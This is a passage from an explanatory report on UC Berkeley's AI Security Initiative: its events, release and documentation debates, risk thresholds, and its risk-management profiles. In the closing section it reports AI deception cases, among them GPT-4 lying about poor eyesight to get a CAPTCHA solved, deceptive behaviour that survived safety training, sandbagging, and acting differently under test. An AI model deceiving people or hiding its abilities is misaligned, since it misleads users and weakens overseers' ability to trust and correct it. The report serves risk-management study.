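# Talks and webinars of UC Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, 2019 to 2026

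## What is the AI Security Initiative, and which events are its own?

The AI Security Initiative is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies the security risks of artificial intelligence and how governments and companies can manage them. It is part of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley center that works on digital security problems likely to emerge in the coming years. Since its launch in 2019, the initiative has published reports, advised government agencies and held public events. The events include panels on AI governance, symposia for student researchers, and webinars on its guidance for general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks, such as large language models) and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence).

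Identifying the initiative's own events takes some care because several Berkeley groups work on AI policy, and they share buildings, people and, in one case, the name of an event series. Some of the initiative's events also left little record beyond a title.

### The center and the initiative

The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity began with a gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in November 2014, according to its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. In the same report, the center's directors wrote in early 2024 that they had launched the initiative "five years ago". That fits a 2019 launch but doesn't give the month or day.

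The initiative's early research was about world affairs. Researchers looked at how weaknesses in AI systems could feed into automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and new forms of warfare, according to *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* by the policy observatory Digital Watch. *Toward AI Security*, a report from this period, compared the AI strategies and policies of ten countries. In 2020, the initiative's leader, Jessica Newman, analysed 35 attempts to turn AI principles into practice, according to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The initiative also began a year-long project with the California Department of Technology on the AI tools that state agencies, including the Department of Motor Vehicles, were using.

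After that the work moved towards standards. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $25,000 gift for this work in July 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards* (2021). In 2022 Newman, Anthony Barrett and other Berkeley colleagues gave input on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk, according to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *2022 Annual Report*. Barrett, a visiting scholar with the initiative, then led the team that published a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI in 2023. A profile adapts a general risk framework to one kind of technology or user. The events changed in the same way, from a panel on races between AI developers to webinars on guidance that a company's risk staff can apply.

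It is unclear who runs the initiative today. Newman led it from early on, first as a research fellow and later as program director. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, and Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology policy, both call her its director in biographies titled *Jessica Newman*. But Nada Madkour calls herself the director in her own profile, *Nada Madkour*, as it stood in August 2026. A year earlier she was a research fellow and senior standards researcher there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nada Madkour*. Most likely, Madkour took over during that year and the pages about Newman are out of date, since magazines rarely revise old contributor biographies. No announcement of a handover has turned up.

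### The test, and the events that pass it

An event counts as the initiative's own if the initiative hosted or co-hosted it. Having a speaker from the initiative is not enough. For example, Newman has spoken at the United Nations' AI for Good summit and at the World Government Summit, which are not Berkeley events. If the center hosted an event, that is only weak evidence that the event was the initiative's, because the center also holds events on topics such as smart-home privacy and company mergers.

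Two events in the table are less clearly the initiative's own than the rest. The center described the 2022 panel on AI documentation (structured records of how a dataset, model or system was built, tested and meant to be used) as a center event and did not name the initiative, though the subject is squarely within the initiative's work. Nyah Mattison, a summer researcher who worked with both the initiative and Berkeley's Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group, organised the 2023 panel on responsible AI licensing.

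The best-documented event is the October 2025 panel on risk thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer commits to act. UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* lists the initiative as host, and the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (2025) names the five billed speakers.

| Event | Date | Format | Billed speakers | Recording |
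|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Race(s) to the Bottom?" | Not confirmed | Panel, about 65 minutes | Not confirmed | Listed only |
| Symposium on AI tools in California state government, with the CITRIS Policy Lab | Planned for early summer 2021; not confirmed that it took place | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Can Documentation Improve Accountability for Artificial Intelligence?" | 2022; day not confirmed | Online panel, about 56 minutes | Not confirmed | Listed only |
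| AI Policy Hub symposium, first cohort | April 2023; day not confirmed | Online | Fellows of the 2022–23 cohort | Yes: the center linked to a recap |
| Panel on responsible AI licensing | 2023; day not confirmed | Panel | Not confirmed | Yes: the center linked to a recap |
| Webinars on the profiles for general-purpose AI and agentic AI | 2023 or later; days not confirmed | Online; about 59 minutes for version 1.0 of the general-purpose profile | Not confirmed | Version 1.0 listed only |
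| AI Policy Hub symposium, second cohort | Not confirmed, nor that it took place | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| AI Policy Research Symposium, third cohort | 22 April 2025 | In person | Gideon Lichfield (keynote) and six fellows | Not confirmed |
| "Establishing AI Risk Thresholds" | 22 October 2025, 11 am Pacific time | Livestreamed panel, one hour | Sarah Myers West, Marc Rotenberg, Niki Iliadis, Leonie Koessler, Nada Madkour | Not confirmed |

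"Listed only" means that a video listing gives a title and running time but no date or speakers. The same listing includes a 59-minute video, "AI Language Models: Mitigating Harms through Responsible Research and Publication". Its topic would fit the initiative, but its host is unconfirmed, so it is not in the table.

### The launch, and the race to the bottom

The initiative started in 2019, but no launch event is confirmed. It may have started with only an announcement and a report.

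"AI Race(s) to the Bottom?" is the obvious candidate for the launch, but without a date it can't be identified as such. The only evidence is its full title, which presents it as a panel discussion from the initiative. The panel could easily have accompanied *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report by Will Hunt, a graduate researcher at the initiative. Hunt interviewed experts to find out whether aviation and other industries are adopting AI in a "race to the bottom", nearly the same phrase as in the panel's title.

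The argument behind the panel's title is that rivals cut their safety work because each fears losing by waiting. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, applies this argument to companies and countries in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*. Companies in a race have a growing incentive to put speed before safety, and a race between the United States and China could lead both to skimp on testing. The plural in the panel's title may refer to these two races, though that is a guess.

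An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two companies, A and B, are about to release competing AI models into a market worth 100. If both run full safety tests, or both skip them, they release at the same time and get 50 each. If only one skips, it releases first and gets 80, and the other gets 20. Testing costs 10. Each company that skips its tests creates a 20% chance of an accident, which would cost each company 100 in lawsuits and lost trust, whoever caused it. Each decision to skip therefore costs each company 20 on average.

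| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A loses 10, B gets 60 |
| **A skips** | A gets 60, B loses 10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B tests, A makes 40 by testing and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A loses 10 by testing and makes 10 by skipping. Skipping is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and make 10 each, when they could have made 40 each by testing. This can happen even if both companies are careful, well informed and aware of the better outcome, because a company that tests alone gets the worst result, a loss of 10.

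The trap depends on L, the average cost that one company's skipping imposes on each company (20 in the example). If its rival tests, a company does better by skipping when 80 − L is more than 40. If its rival skips, it does better by skipping when 50 − 2L is more than 10 − L. Each condition holds only when L is below 40. Above 40, fear of an accident is enough to make each company test. The companies do better when both test than when both skip if 40 is more than 50 − 2L, which means L is above 5. The trap therefore exists when L is between 5 and 40. Below 5, the companies are content to skip, but that may still be bad for the public, whose harm the table doesn't include.

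That makes Hunt's choice of aviation interesting. A crash is ruinous for a manufacturer, which suggests that L is high in aviation and that any race to the bottom there should be weak. L may be much lower for a chatbot maker.

In this example, a regulator could end the race. With L at 20, fining each company more than 20 for skipping testing would make testing the better choice whatever its rival did. Countries have no regulator above them, so they would need an agreement and some way to check that the other side was keeping it. Governments can also race each other in lawmaking, when each holds back rules for fear of driving its companies abroad.

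### The AI Policy Hub symposia

The AI Policy Hub's symposia count as joint events because the initiative runs the Hub with the CITRIS Policy Lab, an arrangement CITRIS announced at the Hub's launch. CITRIS is a University of California technology research center, and the Policy Lab is its arm for technology and society. The Hub trains Berkeley graduate students to turn their research into policy proposals. It opened in 2022 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and took in 18 fellows across three cohorts, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

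The first cohort presented its work online in April 2023. Its six members came from statistics, computer science, information studies and public policy. Angela Jin was studying how defence lawyers could test the reliability of software whose output prosecutors use as evidence. Cedric Whitney was working on algorithmic disgorgement, a remedy that makes a company remove improperly used data from a trained model. Zhouyan Liu studied China's technology policy and digital surveillance, and Micah Carroll studied recommender systems' incentives to manipulate their users.

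The second cohort's six fellows worked on topics such as deception by language models and computer vision for first responders. A symposium in spring 2024 would have fitted the pattern, but there is no clear record of one. One of two undated symposium videos, about 92 and 85 minutes long, may be from that year.

The third symposium is much better documented. Policymakers, technologists and academics met at Berkeley on 22 April 2025, as CITRIS's *AI Policy Symposium showcases leading AI governance research* (2025) reports. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, gave the keynote. According to CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, he spoke about how technology journalism is changing and the responsibility of policymakers and innovators to align AI systems with public values.

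The fellows' talks were narrower and more practical. Syomantak Chaudhuri spoke about differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or results so that nobody can pick out one person's information, and about how users could set their own level of protection without making a model unreliable. Jaiden Fairoze presented cryptographic methods for verifying where an AI system came from. Mengyu Han discussed ways to collect reports of AI incidents, and Audrey Mitchell discussed safeguards for AI in legal proceedings. Ezinne Nwankwo spoke about data-driven tools in social services, and Laura Pathak spoke about how to involve people affected by an AI system in its development.

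### Did Stuart Russell speak at an initiative event?

No available record places Stuart Russell at an AI Security Initiative event. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a campus group that does technical research on AI safety. Two of his Berkeley talks could be mistaken for Initiative events, but neither meets the criteria for one.

Russell was scheduled to give a talk titled "AI: What's To Be Done?" on 21 October 2025. He was to argue that Alan Turing was right in 1951 to worry about machines escaping human control, but wrong to think doom was inevitable. UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week organised the talk. Its co-sponsors, according to UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's *AI*, were the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science and the Public, and Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. The year is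 missing from that notice and comes from an events aggregator's copy, Happening Next's *AI* (2025).

The initiative was not a host of this talk, though someone could easily credit it to the initiative. The initiative held its own panel on risk thresholds the next morning, as part of the same week. Russell spoke in Sutardja Dai Hall, where the center had moved its offices in 2022. Newman also sits on the faculty advisory board of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, one of the co-sponsors.

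The earlier talk, "How Not To Destroy the World With AI", took place on 5 April 2023. CITRIS presented it with the Berkeley AI Research Lab as part of the CITRIS Research Exchange, a lecture series that has run since 2008. The series is easy to confuse with the center's own Research Exchange, where its grantees present their work.

The center's series included a session called "Long-Term Security Implications of AI/ML Systems" (ML stands for machine learning). The video is listed at nearly two hours, but the session's date and speakers are unconfirmed. It may have taken place in 2020, when the center split its Research Exchange into three themed events and funded work on secure machine learning, among other topics. Russell could have taken part, but the session would still count as the center's event unless the initiative co-hosted it. He could also have spoken at "AI Race(s) to the Bottom?",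 whose speakers are also unconfirmed, or at a launch event, if there was one.

Russell's own center has published lists of his talks, but an event's absence from them is only weak evidence that he didn't speak at it. CHAI's *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* covers May to September 2020 and includes lectures in London, Beijing and Geneva but nothing for the initiative. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) covers May 2022 to May 2023 and also includes nothing for the initiative. However, the report credits him with hundreds of talks and media appearances in that year, and its section on his talks and honours omits even the April 2023 lecture on his own campus.

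The subject of the early panel doesn't tell us much either. Russell does make the race argument. At a summit in India, he told the news agency AFP that the heads of AI companies are locked in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, as reported in Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. The closest link between Russell and an initiative event is Micah Carroll, who was in the first group of AI Policy Hub fellows and was also a graduate student at Russell's center and one of Russell's co-authors.

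## What did the governance panels examine?

Three Berkeley panels dealt with decisions that AI developers mostly make for themselves: whether to publish a language model, what to document about an AI system, and when a system has become too dangerous to release. No transcripts have turned up, so the speakers' remarks are unknown. The disputes over these decisions are easier to reconstruct, because researchers, including some of the scheduled speakers, have written a lot about them.

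### Whether to publish a language model

Judging by its title, "AI Language Models: Mitigating Harms through Responsible Research and Publication" examined how researchers can share work on language models without helping people who would misuse it. Its host, date and speakers are still unknown.

One well-known answer is staged release, in which a developer publishes a weaker version of a model, watches what people do with it, and then decides whether to publish a stronger one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, releasing a small version in February and the full one in November. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, studied that release as part of a wider change. AI researchers had routinely put their software online, and some were now holding it back.

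Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, describes other ways to hold back a model. In delayed release, the developer waits until safeguards are ready. In timed release, it announces a date in advance so that others can prepare. In evented release, it waits for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. A developer can also share a model only with researchers it trusts. These methods mostly make a model harder to copy or misuse for a while, and can't guarantee that nobody ever will.

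One argument for withholding publication is that there may be no way to fix the weaknesses a model exploits. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, so that it can be repaired before attackers hear about it. Partnership on AI points out that this often doesn't work for AI. If a model can produce convincing fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which nobody can patch. Publication also can't be undone, because once a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are online, anyone can keep a copy.

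The case against restricting access is that outsiders can't check a model they can't use. After OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, participants in a discussion covered by BigDATAwire (2021) asked who got access, why, and how anyone could properly test the model for bias without wider availability. Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023) reports a broader case for openness from Joelle Pineau of Meta, who argued that collaboration produces better solutions faster and that companies should "aim for extreme transparency". A company can also call its secrecy responsible when it is really protecting its intellectual property.

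Withholding also works badly when only one developer does it. If a lab waits for safeguards, a competitor can use the delay to launch something similar without them, which is the race to the bottom again. Staged release depends on problems appearing early, but a small model that writes clumsy spam is poor evidence about whether a much larger one can write a working computer virus.

The debate has since shifted, partly because so many capable models are already public. For models that anyone can download, the useful question is how to make them safer. At a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, participants drew up a research agenda on openness and safety. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders took part in the meeting and its preparation (François, Péran and Bdeir, 2025).

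### What to write down about an AI system

The documentation panel took place online on 25 May 2022, at noon Pacific time. Partnership on AI's listing, *Can Documentation Improve Accountability for Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), credits the initiative with holding the panel, which largely settles the earlier doubt about whose event it was. The listing names only Christine Custis, who ran Partnership on AI's documentation project, ABOUT ML, and the other speakers are unknown.

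By then several large companies had their own formats for documenting AI, and the panel's question was whether the industry could or should standardise them. The formats cover different things. Suppose a company runs a video app, and AI chooses what each person sees next:

| Document | What it describes | What it might record about the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Where the viewing data came from, how staff cleaned it and which groups are missing |
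| Model card | One trained model | What the model is for, and how well it predicts viewing choices for different ages and languages |
| System card | A whole product, with all its models and filters | How the prediction model, the spam filter and the advertising software together decide what appears |
| Reward report | A system that keeps learning from feedback | What the designers chose to reward, what side effects they expected and what changed after launch |

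The reward report, the least familiar of these, is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the designers reward watch time, the system may learn to favour videos that keep people up at night. The datasheet and model card would both look fine, since the data could be clean and the predictions accurate. The problem is the choice of reward, and it may appear only after launch, so the designers have to keep updating the report.

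Documentation often disappoints in practice. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, analysed 37 proposed formats and 22 works with evidence on how well such formats work in use. They started from an existing review and Partnership on AI's reading list, then asked experts for more and searched the archives of two computing conferences. They stopped when new papers added no new themes.

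They found four ways in which documentation is supposed to help. It can inform the people who use a system, help teams work together on risks, make developers think about ethics, and encourage better habits in general. They also found four kinds of obstacle:

- Staff have too little time and too few incentives to do the work.
- Information gets lost between different parts of an organisation.
- People who notice an ethical problem may not be able to act on it.
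- The paperwork doesn't fit into the way engineers actually work.

The last obstacle matters because some facts are very hard to recover later. Nobody can work out from a finished model how people labelled its training data or which legal reviews it went through.

This is decent evidence about the kinds of failure, but not about how common each one is. Winecoff and Bogen picked papers for relevance rather than by fixed rules, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have reached different conclusions. The most striking number may be one they mention in passing, that only eight of the 37 proposed formats came with any evidence about their use.

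On the panel's question, Winecoff and Bogen treat standardisation as a trade-off. A common form makes systems easier to compare, but no single form suits every reader. The technical reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2 can run past 50 pages, a length that is useful to AI researchers but not to most other people.

The names of the formats have also changed in meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly a report on safety tests, with chapters on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), on whether the model deceives its users, and, starting on page 71, on dangerous capabilities. Documents like this are now one of the main ways outsiders learn that a model has crossed one of its developer's own safety limits.

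### Who decides when to stop

The panel on 22 October 2025 was set up to compare the thresholds that companies set for themselves with the red lines that governments were considering. In its notice, the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity asked, "Who is responsible for hitting the brakes?" The announced speakers included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, Leonie Koessler of the European Commission and the initiative's Nada Madkour.

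A company threshold is a promise that a developer makes about its own models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the points at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The trigger is usually a capability, something the model manages to do in a test. Each company chooses its thresholds, decides how to test for them, judges the results and is responsible for enforcement, although some laws now require developers to publish their safety frameworks.

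A red line is a rule set by a government, and a company that crosses it breaks the law. It can forbid either a use of AI or a capability. Uses are easier to ban, and the EU's AI Act already bans some. To enforce a ban on a capability, a regulator has to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it, and perhaps before the developer finishes training it. A worldwide red line would also require a verifiable agreement between states, as would ending a race between them.

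Red lines and thresholds can work together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the initiative's main paper on the subject, gives the example of a model that can copy itself. It treats this ability as a possible red line but recommends setting the threshold several levels earlier, so that developers act while there is still room for error.

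The team drew on existing research and on company and government policies, and ran no experiments. They held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024, published a draft that month, and revised it after an online workshop on 16 December. The draft focused on deliberate misuse of powerful models, and the final version added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses.

The paper lists Stuart Russell among those who attended one or both meetings, so he took part in the initiative's work, though in an expert consultation rather than at a public event.

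Raman and colleagues mainly recommend leaving a margin of safety. For models whose weights will be public, they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert level, because the developer can't withdraw such a model and users can strip out its safeguards. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, since people so often find ways around them, and that developers should have to make the case that a model is safe instead of waiting for others to show that it is dangerous.

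They don't want companies to set the thresholds alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set them, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crosses one. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a company can always stop a training run but may not want to.

Researchers also disagree about what a threshold should measure. Koessler and co-authors argued in 2024 for defining thresholds mainly by risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Raman and colleagues see the appeal but doubt that anyone can estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. Capability is easier to measure but is an imperfect stand-in for risk, because a model might explain how to make a weapon to someone who can't get the materials. Raman and colleagues recommend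 using several measures together and accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

### An example: help with cyberattacks

One of Google's thresholds was for a model that would cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. In 2025 Google disclosed in a model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level, set below that threshold, and that a later version might reach the threshold within months. It sped up its work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether Gemini had crossed it and what to do next.

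The initiative's own cyber threshold covers models that can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, that change attackers' methods faster than defences can develop, or that make new targets worth attacking. For example, a small clinic may not be worth a week of a skilled hacker's time, but it could become a target if a model can do the work in ten minutes.

To test for this, Raman and colleagues favour uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model to what they can do without it. In a made-up example, 10 out of 100 people break into a practice network using only the internet, and 20 out of another 100 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, so the model would seem to pass if the threshold were 15 points.

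But with groups this small, the true uplift could plausibly be from about 0 to 20 points. The paper lets developers compare the threshold with either the average result or the top of the range. The model passes on the average but fails on the top of the range, so the developer should run a larger study. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would shrink to about 7 to 13 points, and the model would pass on both.

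The comparison group matters just as much. If the developer compares each new model with its last one instead of with the internet, five models in a row could each add 10 points without crossing the 15-point threshold. The success rate would still have climbed from 10% to 60%. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and reject such comparisons outright for models with public weights.

The paper's own thresholds aren't this precise. They use phrases like "sufficient expertise" and "highly sophisticated" attacks, and the sample thresholds for other risks have x and y in place of percentages. The paper is best read as a template that others still have to fill in. By its own standard, different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict, but wording this loose might lead them to different ones.

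Under a government red line, the law might forbid anyone to release the same model if it could break into well-defended networks without human help. An official laboratory would test the model, and if it failed, the developer could not sell it, however much it had spent on it. If the company released the model anyway, a regulator could fine the company or, if the weights were not already public, order it to withdraw the model.

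Defenders need the same skill. A model that finds a hole in a browser can help the browser's maker close it, so a flat ban would take the tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Raman and colleagues think cyber capabilities call for more flexible limits than biological weapons do, partly because patching software is usually quicker and cheaper than building physical defences. Governments could instead forbid only the harmful use, but breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, and that doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that is good at it.

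### Where the limits stand in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. Its earlier models had reached only "High". Expert-led tests had shown that the model could find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and could build working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). At "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026).

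Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused Astra about a month earlier after it triggered safety protocols. OpenAI then released the model for defensive uses only, and is opening the more advanced cyber functions step by step through a programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). This is staged release again, but the stages now differ in which functions people can use, whereas GPT-2's differed in model size. Newman and colleagues had wanted thresholds to lead developers to say no to a release. This threshold clearly changed the terms of Astra's release, but it didn't lead OpenAI to refuse it.

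Governments have achieved much less. A month before the Berkeley panel, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked them to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 200 prominent people signed, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the red lines to build on and enforce companies' voluntary commitments, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the time that the call would change little in practice, largely because of American opposition.

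That prediction has held up so far. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The US government has restricted particular models, though. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns for European AI, treated the order as proof that Europe relies too much on American suppliers. The models were available again by 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis from October. The order took effect at once, but it only limited who could use two models and set no general rule about what a company may build.

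The closest thing to a joint approach is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. It commits them to a common framework for testing advanced models, including for misuse in cyberattacks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The documentation panel had asked about something similar four years earlier. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training. But the declaration doesn't prohibit any capability or set penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

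Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that schedule, the framework could arrive nearly eleven months after the red-lines campaign's deadline.

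## How do the risk-management profiles presented in the webinars work?

The initiative has presented two risk-management profiles in webinars. The profile for general-purpose AI came out in 2023, with an update in January 2025, and the profile for agentic AI followed in February 2026. Companies can use as much or as little of either profile as they like, since neither is law.

No account of the webinar on version 1.0 of the general-purpose profile has turned up. The closest record of how the team explained its work at the time is *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), a set of slides by its leader, Anthony Barrett. They describe the draft profile and come from a talk he gave on 10 October 2023 to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. ANSI, not the initiative, hosted the talk, and Barrett said the views in it were his own.

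By then the team had published two full drafts, held several workshops and heard from more than 70 people. In his slides, Barrett promised version 1.0 by the end of 2023 and version 1.1 by the end of 2024. The team met the first deadline and missed the second by a few weeks.

### Building on the NIST framework

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for every kind of AI, so it is very general. Its *govern* function covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers finding the risks, *measure* covers assessing them, and *manage* covers deciding what to do about them. Each function breaks down into numbered outcomes. Map 1.5, for example, is that an organisation has decided how much risk it will tolerate and written this down.

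*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies set risk limits that rule out any model with a substantial chance of causing severe harm that its safeguards can't adequately prevent. A company therefore can't meet the recommendation just by declaring a high tolerance for risk. The limits should reflect society's view of what is unacceptable as well as the company's. For the most advanced models, companies should also leave a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit.

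The team went through the whole framework like this, adding advice where general-purpose models raise special problems and copying in passages from NIST's own guidance. They added nothing for some outcomes, such as defining the business value of an AI system. The format was still new when they started. In 2022, while the framework was a draft, NIST (2022) listed Barrett for a panel called "Exactly What Is an AI RMF Profile?"

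A company can also use the profile with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. A companion document matches the profile's guidance to the clauses of that standard and to the EU's AI Act. The team refers companies to existing standards for ordinary computer security, such as protecting an office network.

The profiles are mainly for the few developers that build the largest models. The guidance applies even when a developer restricts a model to its own staff, because anyone with access might misuse it. It also applies to models with public weights. Companies that build products on someone else's model need only part of the guidance, generally not the expensive part. Makers of small, single-purpose AI systems don't need it.

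### The nine basic steps

The full profile is long, so the team picked out nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it:

| Step | NIST outcome |
|---|---|
| Review all the steps below before each major investment or release, and decide whether to go ahead | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that your organisation is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
| Set limits on acceptable risk | Map 1.5 |
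| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects | Map 1.1 |
| Work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Have testers attack and probe the model, known as red-teaming | Measure 1.1 |
| Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Add safeguards throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report the risks to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 |

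Barrett's ANSI slides listed only seven of these. They left out taking on the work you are best placed to do and tracking risks that nobody can measure. Tracking these risks matters a lot for new technology, since otherwise a company could drop a risk from its plans just because it had no good test.

Most of the nine steps are broad, but some of the detailed advice is specific. For example, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers increase the computing power used to train their most advanced models by no more than three times at each stage, and test the model after every increase to catch a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

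This could be costly. Suppose a developer wants to use 100 times as much computing power as it did for its last model. It would need at least four models in between, using roughly 1.2, 3.7, 11 and 33 times as much as the last one. Training each of these from scratch would add about half to the final model's computing bill. The developer would also lose time to any competitor that went straight to 100.

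### An example: a model that deceives people

This example uses an invented developer, bank and numbers, but the guidance comes from version 1.1. The developer is about to train a large model and worries that it might deceive its users. The bank plans to build a debt-advice service on the model.

Under *govern*, the developer first settles who is responsible. Barrett and colleagues suggest an arrangement called three lines of defence. The research team handles risks day to day and reports to the chief executive, while a separate risk team and the internal auditors each report to the board. The board therefore doesn't have to rely on the people who most want to launch the model for information about its safety.

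The developer also has to divide the work with the bank. The developer tests the model for deception because it has the training data and the early versions. The bank works out how a false answer could hurt someone in debt and reports serious problems to the developer. If the bank substantially changes the model with further training, it should consider taking on some of the developer's testing.

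Under *map*, the developer looks at how bad the problem could be. Evidence suggests it should take deception seriously. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model persuaded a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers had told it to gain power and become hard to shut down, but hadn't told it to lie. Anthropic's researchers trained models to be deceptive and then couldn't remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

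The developer then sets its limit before it has any results, so that it isn't tempted to choose a convenient one. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company would not build or release an AI agent if it was good enough at manipulation or deception to cause physical or psychological harm, and there was also a substantial chance that it would depart from what people intended in ways that nobody could adequately prevent or detect. A very persuasive agent that reliably does what it is told could stay within this limit. A fraudster might still find it useful, so the developer has to deal with misuse separately.

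Under *measure*, the developer's red team and an outside one try to get the model to deceive them. They test an early version and then the finished model, because the later stages of training can introduce new behaviour. Barrett and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice that experts need to work closely with a model for more than 100 hours to understand what it can do in a given field.

Even good results leave a lot of doubt. If the testers also look at 300 typical conversations and find no harmful deception, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At a million conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 harmful ones daily. The model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, or hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer can't reliably quantify that risk, but it should still record it and revisit it.

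Under *manage*, the developer decides whether to go ahead. It chooses a staged release through its own servers, where it can switch the model off if problems appear, and it sets the conditions for a shutdown in advance. If it wanted to publish the weights, it should do that last, after enough time without serious problems. It also publishes a system card describing the risks it found, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers.

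In the third week, the bank reports that the service falsely told several customers it had sent forms to their creditors. The developer checks the report against its conditions, stops the model's use for debt advice and repeats its tests. It also has to tell other companies that use the model for similar work, since they may have the same problem without knowing it.

The process makes it harder for the developer to overlook the problem, but the developer still has to decide whether to stop. Another developer with the same evidence might judge the chance of harm to be less than "substantial" and continue. In both companies, the people who make the final decision would also lose money by stopping.

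### Testing the guidance on real models

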